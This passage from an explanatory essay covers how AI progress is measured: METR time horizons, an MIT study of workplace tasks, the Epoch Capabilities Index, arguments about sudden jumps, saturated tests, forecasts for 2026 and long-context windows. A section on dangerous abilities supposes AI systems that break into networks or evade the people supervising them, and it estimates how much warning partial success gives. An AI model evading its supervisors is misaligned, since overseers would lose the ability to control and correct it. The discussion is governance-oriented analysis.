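The agent goes from nearly useless to fairly dependable in under two years, although it improves at a steady rate throughout. High reliability takes much longer. Ord estimates that after agents reach 50% success on tasks of a given length, they take about one year to reach 80% and about four years to reach 99%. A hacker who accepts 50% success could therefore start using agents years before a bank that needs 99%, and the bank would have those years as notice.

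The formula assumes that failures are independent of each other and cannot be repaired. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) describes experiments in which models that answered without first reasoning made more errors per step after they had already made some. Alibaba's Qwen3 stayed fairly stable over 100 turns when it reasoned first.

People seem to recover from mistakes better than the formula predicts. In the data Ord used, they succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half. The formula then implies a success rate of about 6% at twelve hours, but theirs was above 20%. Ord notes that mixing people of different ability could produce the same pattern.

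Correcting errors along the way can greatly improve an agent's success on long tasks. If the agent with 99% accuracy per step catches and fixes half its errors, its success rate over 100 steps rises from 37% to 61%. If it fixes nine in ten, the rate rises to 90%. Better error correction alone could therefore make many long tasks feasible at about the same time.

### How researchers measure a time horizon

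The data come from *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues at METR, 2025), which introduced the time horizon. Its 170 tasks are mostly in software and machine learning. The shortest, such as picking out which of four files is a shell script, take a person a few seconds. Finding and fixing a bug in the input to a molecular simulation takes nine minutes, and making a financial program run much faster takes eight hours. The longest task takes about 30 hours.

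The researchers paid skilled professionals to attempt most of the tasks and averaged the times of the successful attempts. For 21 tasks they had to rely on estimates. They then ran each AI agent about eight times on every task, scored each run automatically as a success or a failure, and fitted an S-curve:

ln(p ÷ (1 − p)) = β × (ln h − ln t)

The left side is the log-odds of success, where p is the chance of success. The log-odds are 0 when p is 50%, about 0.4 at 60% and about 2.2 at 90%. On the right, t is how long the task takes a human, h is the agent's 50% time horizon, and β determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer.

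The horizon grew from 2 seconds for GPT-2 in 2019 to 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3 in 2025, doubling about every seven months (207 days, 95% confidence interval 166 to 240). The 80% horizon was four to six times shorter but grew at almost the same rate. Agents did worse on "messier" tasks, such as those without clear feedback, but improved on them at a similar pace.

A single model's horizon is a rough estimate. *How to game the METR plot* points out that Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded on almost 60% of tasks lasting one to two hours, yet had an estimated horizon of 59 minutes because it failed every task lasting two to four hours. More oddly, an analysis of modelling choices by METR (2026) found that Claude Opus 4.6's estimated horizon would have fallen from 12 hours to 9 if the model had passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, because the fitted curve would have become steeper.

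An agent's time horizon also depends on which people it is compared with. On changes to METR's own code, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the regular maintainers, so the same agent would have a much longer horizon when compared with contractors. The trend in horizons is more reliable than any single estimate, because a task that is unusually easy or hard for AI shifts the estimates for all models in the same direction.

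A two-hour horizon doesn't mean that an agent works alone for two hours, or that people can safely hand it any two-hour task. METR (2026) adds that horizons are 40 to 100 times shorter for using a computer by sight than for software work.

### A flat curve across thousands of workplace tasks

On METR's tasks, AI's success rate falls steeply as tasks get longer, so each improvement brings a narrow band of longer tasks within reach. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026), a study from MIT's FutureTech lab, calls this pattern a crashing wave. It contrasts this with a rising tide, in which AI improves at short and long tasks together and no group of workers is caught by surprise.

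To find out which is more common, they started from a US government database of job tasks. They used GPT-4 to pick out the tasks in which a language model might cut the time needed by at least 10%, and GPT-5 to turn these into short written scenarios. The July 2026 version of the study covers 6,648 tasks and 41 models released between June 2023 and August 2025. Workers with at least six months' experience in the occupation rated the models' answers from 1 to 9, without being told that AI had written them. A score of 7 or more meant a manager would accept the answer without edits.

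The study collected 60,845 ratings, and 60% of them were 7 or higher. Only 27% of answers got a 9, which meant the work was better than an average employee's. Success depended little on task length. When a task was ten times as long, the log-odds of success were 0.27 lower, a drop of about 6.6 percentage points from the average success rate. In about half of the 22 job families, the study found no statistically significant relationship between length and success.

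Newer models did better than older ones by about the same amount at every task length. For the best models of each period, the success rate on tasks of about an hour and a half rose from 60% in the second quarter of 2024 to over 70% in the third quarter of 2025. Mertens and colleagues project success rates of 88 to 97% on most of the tasks by 2030 if progress continues at that rate. They regard this as an upper bound because growth in computing power may slow.

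### The same gain can look gradual or explosive

The study reports the same progress in two ways. A rise of ten percentage points in 15 months sounds gradual, but the length of task models can do at a given success rate doubled every 2.7 months, more than twice as fast as in METR's data.

Going from 60% to 70% raises the log-odds by 0.44. Since a tenfold increase in length costs only 0.27, the newer models could take on tasks 10^(0.44/0.27), or about 43 times, as long and still succeed 60% of the time. That is 5.4 doublings in 15 months, or one every 2.8 months. (The study's own fit to the best models has a slightly steeper slope, 0.308, and a gain of 0.411 a year, which gives 2.7 months.)

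The result of this calculation depends mostly on the slope, which is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The table varies only the slope and keeps the rise from 60% to 70%. Mertens and colleagues got a slope of 1.08 when they refitted the METR data. If a single model's 80% horizon is one-fifth as long as its 50% horizon, its slope is about 2.

| Fall in log-odds per tenfold length | Increase in task length at 60% success | Doubling time over 15 months |
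|---|---|---|
| 0.27 | 43-fold | 2.8 months |
| 1.08 | 2.6-fold | 11 months |
| 2 | 1.7-fold | 20 months |

Mertens and colleagues also point out that when success rates barely fall as tasks get longer, a tiny improvement produces an enormous increase in the horizon, so they prefer to measure progress by success rates. Their fitted slope implies that the 50% horizon is about 30,000 times as long as the 80% horizon. In 2025, the same models would have had a horizon of a few minutes at 80% success and most of a working year at 50%. The 50% horizon would be far longer than nearly all the tasks in the survey.

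The horizon grew faster on the MIT study's workplace tasks, but the chance of completing a given task grew faster on METR's. With a slope of 2 and a horizon that doubled every 207 days, the log-odds of success on METR's tasks rose by about 1.05 a year, which would take an agent from 50% to 74% on a task of fixed length. The rise of 0.41 a year in the MIT study would take it from 50% to 60%.

The slope can also vary within one set of tasks. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's results for 26 AI systems on a newer set of 228 tasks. They found that tasks lasting from 2 to 30 minutes were about equally hard for AI. Increasing the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than increasing it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

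This doesn't overturn the long-run trend. When Nguyen and Fithian estimated each system's ability without converting it into human time, the result almost matched METR's chart after rescaling. But a sudden rise in the horizon is weak evidence of a sudden rise in ability unless the curve is steep at that point.

### Why the two studies disagree

The most likely reason is that the tasks fail in different ways. Mertens and colleagues explain the slope with a model in which a task has a chain of critical steps and a single mistake ruins the result. The curve is steep if longer tasks have much longer chains. Many programming tasks are like this, because one wrong function can break everything that depends on it. A marketing plan that takes three days may have more sections than one that takes three hours, but a weak section need not spoil the others.

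The grading differs as well. METR's automatic tests reject a program that doesn't do what the task requires, while a person reading a long answer may miss a serious error or reject good work as a matter of taste. Random mistakes flatten the curve. If raters misjudged one answer in five, the slope near the middle would shrink by 40%. Rating errors are unlikely to explain the whole difference, though, because raters would have to misjudge about 38% of answers to reduce the slope from 1.08 to 0.27.

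Mertens and colleagues tested other explanations. Errors in the reported length of tasks would also flatten the curve, but the typical error would have to be more than fivefold to account for the gap. Dropping the shortest tasks from METR's data barely changed the slope of its curve, and curves for individual models in the MIT data were mostly as flat as the combined one.

How each team chose its tasks may matter more. METR's researchers mostly write tasks that models can't yet do but might manage within one or two years, according to its note on limitations. The MIT team kept only tasks that GPT-4 classified as suitable for AI help, then used GPT-5 to check that a language model could complete each scenario from the text alone. These filters may have removed many of the long tasks that AI would have failed.

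The format also simplified long tasks. Each scenario gave all the necessary information in about 150 words, and answers were limited to 700 words. A project that takes a worker a week usually involves finding information, using software and dealing with other people. The survey tested little of that, as Mertens and colleagues acknowledge. They argue that the word limit should have hurt performance most on long tasks and so made the curve steeper. That may be true of the limit alone, but supplying all the information in advance probably made long tasks easier.

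The study is good evidence that AI improves gradually at producing the kind of documents office workers write. It is much weaker evidence about whether an agent can carry out a week-long project, where steps depend on one another and nobody supplies the facts in advance. METR's steeper curve is the better guide for such projects, although METR's tasks are also tidier than most real projects.

### Dangerous abilities and the warning from partial success

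The S-curve is a reason to worry about dangerous abilities even if AI progress is perfectly smooth. The danger depends on whether a system can break into a defended network or evade the people supervising it, and success at either could go from rare to reliable while general skill rises at its usual pace. Several such abilities may also depend on much the same skill and so arrive close together. If one lags behind, researchers get time to study the others before it arrives, but the others will be stronger by then.

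The usual reply is that partial success gives warning. A system that can reliably break into a network was probably preceded by one that managed it one time in ten. Governance time can then be calculated from log-odds. Suppose that 10% success counts as the warning and 50% as the danger level, a difference of 2.2:

- At METR's pace for 2019 to 2025, governance time would be about 25 months.
- At METR's faster pace since 2023, a doubling every 131 days according to METR (2026), it would be about 16 months if the slope stayed the same.
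- At the pace of the MIT study, it would be more than five years.

Even the steep curve therefore gives more than a year of notice, which is strong evidence that gradual progress need not take everyone by surprise. But this requires someone to test for the right ability and make enough attempts. At a true success rate of 1%, eight attempts will all fail 92% of the time, and it takes about 300 to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one success. The notice is also shorter when attackers can retry freely, since a 10% success rate may already be enough for them.

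The type of task also affects how suddenly AI becomes reliable. Hacking is likely to follow a steep curve like METR's, because every step has to work. Writing persuasive propaganda is closer to the tasks in the MIT study, where a weak paragraph doesn't ruin the rest. Regulators should expect a shorter interval between the first successes and reliable performance in hacking than in propaganda, and should start testing for hacking ability earlier.

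## Measuring the pace of progress and the size of a jump

A new model can perform far better than expected either because progress jumped suddenly or because its steady pace was faster. To tell which happened, researchers need a scale for measuring capability and the trend of earlier models on that scale. They also need tests hard enough to separate the newest models, and in 2026 those began to run out.

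### Sizing a jump in years

AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* defines a discontinuity as an advance that pushes some measure of progress well above what the earlier trend would have predicted. The research group sizes it by the years of earlier progress it equals:

size in years = (new value − value predicted for that date) ÷ earlier gain per year

The result is also how much governance time the jump takes away. For example, the hypothetical agency lost 3.2 months to a 4-point jump.

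The formula divides by the earlier gain, so slow fields produce the largest numbers. AI Impacts (2015) lists jumps in the speed at which a military payload could cross the Atlantic. Columbus's second voyage, at 5.8 knots, counts as 1,465 years of progress, which on a straight-line trend means earlier speeds had risen by at most 0.004 knots a year. The R-7 missile of 1957 counts as only about 500 years, even though it reached about 10,000 knots when the fastest aircraft on the list flew at 288.

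AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* covers 38 technological trends. Twenty had at least one jump of ten or more years of progress, and 15 had one of at least a century. The group looked for trends that might contain jumps, so these figures aren't a base rate for technology in general. Many of the jumps are also doubtful. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) counts only ten events that clearly added more than a century of progress, and five more that clearly added between ten and a hundred years. Grace also remarks that the more basic change is often in the growth rate, so a single event can bring both a jump and faster progress afterwards.

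The jumps that matter for AI policy can be much smaller than any of these. If time horizons double every seven months, a ten-year jump would multiply the horizon by about 145,000, from one-hour tasks to tasks of some 70 working years. A one-year jump would multiply it by only 3.3 and would be too small to appear in AI Impacts' counts, but it would cover almost twice the agency's 6.4 months of notice. The rarity of ten-year jumps therefore gives little reassurance to an institution that has only months to prepare.

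Whether progress looks sudden also depends on the measure. AI Impacts' *Historical Continuity of Progress* puts the first nuclear weapons about 7,000 years ahead of the trend in explosive power per kilogram, but the group sees no obvious jump in explosive power per dollar.

### Arguments for a jump near human-level AI

Around 2018, AI Impacts reviewed the arguments for expecting a large discontinuity near AGI. None persuaded the group that one was more likely than the very low base rate for discontinuities in technology, though it called the question open.

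One argument from evolution is that a small improvement in brains may bring an outsized gain, since humans are vastly more successful than other apes although little evolutionary time separates them. AI Impacts replies that evolution wasn't selecting for science or industry. If it had been, apes with smaller brains might have become fairly good at both. Human success may also owe more to language and shared inventions than to individual intelligence. AI developers do select for useful work, so weaker versions of a skill are more likely to appear first.

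Intelligence might also depend on one simple discovery that will let whoever makes it leap ahead. AI Impacts objects that society has discovered many simple things, yet large jumps are rare. The arrival of reasoning models was a partial test. Ryan Greenblatt (2025) writes in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* that he had seen reasonable arguments that greatly expanding reinforcement learning might bring eight-hour time horizons by August 2025. GPT-5 reached a little over two hours. Greenblatt concluded that progress had sped up by perhaps 50% that year without any very large jump.

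Running many copies of a trained system can amplify a jump but doesn't create one, because the new copies usually replace copies of a slightly worse system. Some people expect a jump because developers can make so many copies, but that is true of all software.

Uneven skills make a better case for a jump. A self-driving car has to be good enough at every part of driving before it can replace a driver, and by then it may be far better than people at noticing bicycles. AI Impacts points out that people usually combine new tools with their own skills long before the tools can replace them, as drivers did with computer navigation. But it concedes that this doesn't work for every skill. For example, a human driver can't use a computer's quick reactions if the computer steers badly.

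The argument closest to the idea of a capability threshold is that steady improvement can bring a sudden payoff, as when a boat that improves a little each year becomes able to reach the next island. AI Impacts answers that people spend more to reach a threshold when they know what it is worth. If a gun becomes a hundred times as useful once its bullets exceed 500 metres a second, makers will pay up to nearly a hundred times as much to build one, so bullet speed may jump while value for money does not. This is a good answer for abilities that developers can foresee and want, but it doesn't cover a dangerous ability that arrives as a by-product of general training, because nobody paid extra to reach it.

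AI Impacts also considered a feedback loop in which AI improves AI research. This would speed up progress rather than cause a discontinuity, but a fast enough loop would look much the same to an institution trying to keep up.

### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

To measure either a jump or a pace across many kinds of task, researchers have to combine benchmarks. The ECI does this with an S-curve:

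score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−s × (C − D)))

C is the model's ability and D is the benchmark's difficulty. The slope s measures how sharply the benchmark separates stronger models from weaker ones. A model scores 50% when its ability equals the difficulty. The table gives the scores for three invented models on three invented benchmarks, all with a slope of 1.

| | Easy (D = 0) | Medium (D = 3) | Hard (D = 6) |
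|---|---|---|---|
| Model A (C = 1) | 73% | 12% | 1% |
| Model B (C = 3) | 95% | 50% | 5% |
| Model C (C = 5) | 99% | 88% | 27% |

Epoch AI starts with the scores and finds the abilities, difficulties and slopes that best reproduce them. It can compare models A and C even if A took only the easy test and C only the hard one, as long as B took both. These links matter because the index covers about 200 models and 50 benchmarks, and a typical model has taken fewer than half of the tests.

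The index's zero point and unit size are conventions. GPT-5 scored 2.7 on an early version of the index and 150 on a later one. A score of 150 therefore doesn't mean 50% more ability than a score of 100.

The spacing between models comes from the assumed curve, on which a rise from 12% to 27% counts as the same gain in ability as a rise from 50% to 73% or from 88% to 95%. Other S-curves can fit the scores about as well, and they would change the spacing but hardly change the order.

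### METR's measurements in 2026

METR's time horizon uses a more concrete unit, the time a person needs for a task. *Time Horizon 1.1*, released in January 2026, raised the number of tasks from 170 to 228, and the number that take a person eight hours or longer from 14 to 31. People had completed only five of those 31 under timed conditions, so the times for the rest are estimates.

The new tasks changed the apparent pace of progress. METR's horizon estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%. From the first GPT-4 to GPT-5, the horizon doubled about every 6.2 months when measured on the old tasks and about every 4.9 months when the same models were measured on the new ones. METR thinks the added tasks probably had a slightly different spread of difficulty.

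The next results pushed the tests to their limit:

| Model | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | at least 16 hours | 8.5 to 55 hours |

When METR added Mythos Preview to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Only five of the 228 tasks were at least that long. In March, METR had corrected a mistake, which lowered recent horizons by up to 20%. It warned that results were becoming more sensitive to choices like the one it had corrected as models completed more of the tasks.

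In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months, a tenfold increase each year. Most of the human times are again estimates.

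Models did worse on work that required judgment. METR asked them to design new evaluations that its researchers could use, and Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the staff found none of the results useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. However, METR rated Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on evaluation design, while every model a year earlier had been clearly below it. There are too few tasks of this kind to estimate a doubling time for judgment.

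Estimates based on ordinary work inside AI companies are lower still. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) uses data published by OpenAI and Google to estimate the length of real tasks that models complete 80% of the time. According to Faisal, these lengths were about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google. Naam also derived horizons from the same models' ECI scores, and these were 33 and 41 times as long. The exact ratios are uncertain, because a small error in the ECI becomes a large one when converted into hours, and because employees may give models tasks that no model could do from the information supplied. But the lower figures are consistent with METR's finding that messy tasks are harder, and with OpenAI's report that its models do worse on employees' tasks than on METR's original ones.

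The pace of progress is easier to establish than the level of capability. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reran the analysis allowing for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people, and found that doubling times changed by less than 10%. The horizons could still be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, which is more than four months of progress at the November pace. *WeirdML time horizons*, which uses a different set of machine-learning problems, gives a similar doubling time of 4.8 months but puts Opus 4.6's horizon at about 38 hours, three times METR's figure. For WeirdML, language models, not people, estimated how long a person would need. Estimating when AI crosses a fixed threshold requires getting both the pace and the level right.

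### Does capability have a natural vertical axis?

Progress since 2024 looks nearly straight on a chart of the ECI but curves sharply upward on a chart of time horizons in hours. One objection to both charts is that capability has no natural scale, so neither shape shows how AI is really progressing.

Saying that one advance was larger than another, or that progress is accelerating, requires a scale with equal steps, such as mass in kilograms. Nobody has shown that ten ECI points add the same amount of ability at the bottom of the scale as at the top, because the assumed curve sets the spacing. Measuring ability in hours has a similar problem. Outside contractors took up to 18 times as long as METR's maintainers on the same code, but few people would call the maintainers 18 times as able.

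The two charts also rest on similar formulas. The log-odds of success depend on ln h − ln t in METR's formula and on C − D in the ECI's, so the logarithm of the horizon corresponds to ability and the logarithm of human time corresponds to difficulty. If ability rises linearly, the horizon rises exponentially. The charts look different mostly because of the choice to plot a number or its logarithm.

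This choice can decide whether a jump is seen. In the invented series below, a new model comes out every four months.

| Month | Horizon | Gain in hours | Gain in doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 hour | | |
| 4 | 2 hours | 1 | 1 |
| 8 | 4 hours | 2 | 1 |
| 12 | 8 hours | 4 | 1 |
| 16 | 32 hours | 24 | 2 |

Measured in doublings, progress is steady until the last model, which arrives four months early. Extrapolating the hours in a straight line from the two preceding models makes the eight-hour model look four months early and the last model 20 months early.

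Real models show the same contradiction. Opus 4.6 added about seven hours to the time horizon of Opus 4.5, more than all earlier models had gained together. Measured in doublings, the gain was 1.3, compared with 13 between GPT-2 and Opus 4.5. METR's trend since 2023 implied about 0.6 doublings in the two and a half months between the two releases, so Opus 4.6 was about three months ahead of the trend. Even that lead is uncertain, because the confidence interval for Opus 4.6 includes the 7.5 hours that the trend predicted.

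The logarithmic scale has the better record for forecasting. METR found that an exponential trend fits its first six years of data much better than a straight line in hours or a hyperbola. This is a good reason to measure jumps in doublings and then convert them into months. The fit doesn't show that each doubling adds the same amount of "true" ability, but an agency doesn't need to know that to plan for a deadline.

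The objection applies more strongly to apparent changes of pace. Both the ECI and METR's horizons seem to rise faster from 2024, and Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds that the speed-up is concentrated in programming and mathematics. Reasoning models arrived that year, but so did many new reasoning benchmarks, which separate models more sharply than older benchmarks do. METR's suite combines a set of very short tasks with a set of longer ones. If success on the longer tasks depends more steeply on ability, steady improvement would look like acceleration as models moved from the short tasks to the longer ones. Both measures could share this flaw, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent measures would be.

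### What remains of the capability ladder

The ranking of models mostly doesn't depend on the scale used to measure capability. If one model beats another on nearly every test, it is very probably the more capable of the two on any scale that preserves order. The date on which a model reaches a given capability doesn't depend on the scale either. A model that can find a certain class of software vulnerability has that ability on the day it passes the test, whether a chart shows its progress as a straight line or a curve.

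A change of scale does not preserve equal spacing between capability levels, so claims that one step was the largest yet, or that the next level is as far away as the last, may hold on one scale and fail on another. The formula for governance time divides a distance by a constant pace, so it works only on a scale where past progress has been roughly linear. If the time horizon is growing exponentially, a forecaster who divides the remaining hours of horizon by the hours gained per year will expect the danger too late.

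Tasks of the same length also do not all become possible at the same time. METR found that on tasks lasting from 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third and had mixed results on the rest. Its 50% horizon fell within that range, but that single figure does not show how much its results differed between tasks. A regulator worried about hacking would learn more from tests of hacking than from a model's position on a general capability scale.

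### What happens to warning when tests run out

A test is saturated when the best models pass almost all of it, so it no longer shows how much stronger a new model is.

The intervals widen because easy successes provide little information. When a tester fits an S-curve with a known slope, each task provides information about the horizon in proportion to p × (1 − p), where p is the model's chance of success. This is 0.25 at a success rate of 50% and only 0.02 at 98%. According to *You're gonna need a bigger boat*, Opus 4.6 passed 98% of the 82 METR tasks that take a person less than four minutes. Together, those 82 tasks provide about as much information as six tasks on which the model succeeds half the time.

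For Mythos Preview, the top of the interval was 6.5 times the bottom. At a doubling every 3.6 months, that range covers nearly ten months of progress, so a jump equal to half a year of progress could easily go unnoticed. Comparisons between models are somewhat more reliable than this suggests, because errors in the tasks shift all the estimates together.

More than six months passed between the notice in May and the new tasks in November. At the pace METR later reported, horizons would have grown about 3.5-fold in that time. If a dangerous ability required a horizon of 40 hours, models would have gone from 16 hours to 40 in under five months, with no reliable measurement in between. An agency that planned to act on the first clear result above 16 hours would have received that result at about the time models gained the dangerous ability, even though progress was steady.

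An important threshold may lie in this range. In Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, Ajeya Cotra of METR observes that it is hard to split an hour of debugging among several people but much easier to split a month-long project. If agents could consistently do 80-hour tasks, manager agents might divide larger projects among them, allowing continuous progress on projects of any size. Cotra doubts that this would fully work, because planning the division requires understanding the whole project, but thinks it might work for a surprisingly large class of software. The time-horizon tests became unreliable well before 80 hours.

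Writing harder tests is slow. Timing humans on two of METR's task sets took several researcher-years and was still incomplete, according to one reply to *You're gonna need a bigger boat*, and it gets harder as tasks get longer. METR and Epoch AI made MirrorCode, a set of long programming tasks in which a model has to rebuild existing software, but models had apparently solved part of it before it was finished. Epoch reported that Opus 4.6 rebuilt a 16,000-line bioinformatics toolkit, which Epoch thought would take an engineer weeks. METR is looking for substitutes, such as using AI to judge how hard a task is, but many of these would no longer measure difficulty in human hours. Each change of measure also breaks the trend needed to identify a jump.

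### How forecasts for 2026 fared

In January 2026, Cotra forecast what the longest 50% horizon on METR's software tasks would be at the end of the year. The median forecast was 24 hours, with a one-in-five chance of less than about 15 hours and the same chance of more than about 40. After Opus 4.6 reached an estimated 12 hours in February, Cotra called the forecast much too conservative and guessed over 100 hours instead.

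METR's November figure of about a working week is at the top of the January range and well below the revised guess. The comparison is rough because METR had changed the tasks. The next table starts with Opus 4.5's five hours in November 2025 and extends each of METR's earlier trends by a year.

| Trend that the forecaster extends | Doubling time | Forecast for November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 to 2025 | 196 days | 18 hours |
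| Since 2023, with the January 2026 tasks | 131 days | 34 hours |
| Since 2024, with the January 2026 tasks | 89 days | 86 hours |

The middle row comes closest to 40 hours. Cotra's original median was too low mainly because it relied heavily on the slower long-run pace, and a jump isn't needed to explain the miss. Cotra then revised the guess in response to one strong result with a very wide confidence interval.

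Another forecast, *METR time horizons*, noted after the January update that horizons were growing about tenfold a year. Its best guess was that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up so much of companies' computing budgets that they could no longer expand it as quickly. METR's latest doubling time of 3.6 months still amounts to tenfold a year, so the slowdown hadn't appeared by November.

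Judgments of *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which AI rapidly takes over AI research, depend heavily on what is measured. Naam finds that the scenario overstated the length of tasks that OpenAI's and Google's models can complete with 80% reliability by a factor of more than 100. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, considers events several months ahead of the scenario because METR estimated that progress at Anthropic was already about twice as fast as before. Naam's figures describe single tasks, while METR's estimate is for a whole company, whose staff can check the models' work and discard the failures. A company could therefore speed up a great deal even if its models still fail at many of the tasks its employees give them.

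## Long context: what a model can do when it can read more at once

One obstacle Aschenbrenner describes in his account of "unhobbling" is that a model may be able to read only a few pages of text at once. GPT-3's context window held about 1,500 words, too few for a long contract or a program with thousands of lines. Several leading models can now take in a million tokens, more than the length of *War and Peace*. The size of the window is a single number that anyone can look up, so long context is a good test of whether steady growth leads to new behaviour at some threshold.

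### Why context used to be short

For every token, a transformer computes three lists of numbers, called a query, a key and a value. Attention compares the token's query with the key of every earlier token, then blends the values, giving most weight to the best matches. A text of n tokens therefore needs about n²/2 comparisons in each attention head. That is 50 million for 10,000 tokens and 5 billion for 100,000, so ten times as much text takes about a hundred times as much computation in this step. The rest of the model's computation grows only in proportion to the length of the text, so attention is a small share of the total for a short question but can be most of it for a long book.

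The model also stores the keys and values of everything it has read, because recomputing them for each new token would be slow:

memory = 2 × layers × key-value heads × numbers per head × bytes per number × tokens

Meta's Llama 3.1 70B has 80 layers with 8 key-value heads each, and each key and value contains 128 numbers. At two bytes per number, storing the keys and values takes about 0.33 megabytes per token, or 42 gigabytes for 128,000 tokens. A million tokens would take 328 gigabytes, more than twice as much as the model's parameters, and each conversation needs separate storage.

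*You don't need long context* (Belcak, Muralidharan and colleagues, 2026) measured the cost of long context windows on rented Nvidia chips. Alibaba's Qwen 3 Coder Next cost seven times as much per generated token with a 256,000-token window as with a 16,000-token one. GLM 5.2, another Chinese model, cost 3.6 times as much. Users rarely notice, because providers usually quote one price per token for any length. But when Anthropic extended Claude Sonnet 4's window to a million tokens in 2025, it made the price per token depend on the length of the prompt, as the programmer Simon Willison noted.

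### How developers extended it

Attention by itself ignores word order, so a model needs information about each token's position. Most models encode this by rotating the queries and keys by angles that depend on position. Training on sequences of up to 8,000 tokens does not cover the angles at position 30,000, so the model tends to fail there. Developers can compress the positions, for example by dividing them all by four, so that position 30,000 becomes 7,500. A refinement called YaRN compresses them unevenly, which helps the model distinguish neighbouring tokens.

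Stretching a model's context window has limits. *LEAPS* (Yen, Mani and colleagues, 2026) applied YaRN to Alibaba's Qwen3 models and tested how well they could find facts in a text. The 8-billion-parameter model scored 97% at 8,000 tokens but only 60% at 64,000.

Further training on long texts helps more. In the same tests, the base version of Llama 3.1 8B scored 54% at 128,000 tokens, while ProLong, a model of the same size whose developers specialised in long-text training, scored 95%. But long documents are scarce, and even in a long document most words can be predicted from the sentences just before them. *Where Does Long-Context Supervision Actually Go?* (2026) describes a method that gives more weight to predictions with a lot of text before them. The method improved results mainly on questions whose evidence was far back in the text.

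Other methods cut the number of comparisons. Some layers of Google's Gemma 4 31B attend only to the nearest 1,024 tokens, while others attend to the whole context. Linear attention replaces the growing store with a fixed-size summary that the model updates at every token. This summary can lose a detail that matters later, so Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 27B uses linear attention in three of every four layers and full attention in the fourth.

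Subquadratic's *Introducing SubQ Savant, an Ultra-Long Context Reasoning Model* (2026) describes a sparse design in which each token takes the same amount of compute however long the text is. The model takes about 10 seconds to start answering when given a million tokens and 45 seconds when given four million. Four times as much text takes 4.4 times as long, whereas full attention would need 16 times as many comparisons.

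### From two thousand tokens to a million

*Context Rot* (Hong, Troynikov and Huber, 2025) credits Gemini 1.5 Pro with introducing the first million-token context window in early 2024. The table shows some of the main steps.

| Date | Model | Context window (tokens) |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | GPT-3 | 2,000 |
| March 2023 | GPT-4 | 32,000 |
| July 2023 | Claude 2 | 100,000 |
| November 2023 | Claude 2.1 | 200,000 |
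| Early 2024 | Gemini 1.5 Pro | 1 million (2 million from May) |
| April 2025 | Llama 4 Scout | 10 million |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 1 million |
| December 2026 | SubQ Savant | 4 million |

In 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the longest context windows had grown about 30-fold a year since mid-2023. Had that rate continued, the two-million-token window of May 2024 would have become about ten billion tokens by November 2026, but the leading companies settled at around a million. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* gives that figure for the model at the top of its intelligence index. TechNode's *Alibaba opens Qwen4-Max preview with a million-token context window* (2026) and *MiniMax launches M4 flagship model with million-token context and domestic chip support* (2026) give the same length for two new Chinese flagships.

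Cost is one reason. Google chose not to release a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro that could take in ten million tokens because it was too expensive to run. Extrapolating a steep trend from two years of data is risky, since much of the early growth in context length came from companies fixing a limit that nobody had tried hard to remove.

### How much of the window a model can use

A model's advertised context window is the longest input it accepts. Its effective context length, the length it can use reliably, may be far shorter. Epoch AI estimated effective length by plotting each model's accuracy on two tests against input length, then finding the length at which accuracy would be 80%.

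| Model | Advertised window | Length at 80% accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro (September 2024) | 2 million | 6,900 |
| Llama 4 Scout (April 2025) | 10 million | 460 |
| GPT-4.1 (April 2025) | 1 million | 2,400 |
| o3 (April 2025) | 200,000 | 126,000 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (June 2025) | 1 million | 877,000 |

The model with the longest context window had the shortest effective length, the amount of text a model can actually use. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 and the reasoning model o3 two days apart, and although o3's window was a fifth the size of GPT-4.1's, its effective length was about 50 times as long. The effective length of the best models grew more than 250-fold in nine months.

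The exact figures are uncertain. Two entries for the March 2025 version of Gemini 2.5 Pro give 123,000 and 14,000 tokens. As with time horizons in the MIT study of office tasks, a small difference in accuracy can move the 80% point a long way. The difficulty of the test matters even more. On a harder setting of one test, the June version scored above 80% only at 8,000 tokens, so a model has no single effective length.

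In the simplest test, a model must find one sentence hidden in a long, unrelated text. RULER, which Nvidia researchers published in 2024, has 13 tasks, including harder kinds of retrieval, following a chain of variables, finding the most common words and combining facts to answer a question. RULER found that only about half of the models advertised as handling 32,000 tokens or more did well at 32,000. Savant now scores 92.6% at four million tokens, according to Subquadratic.

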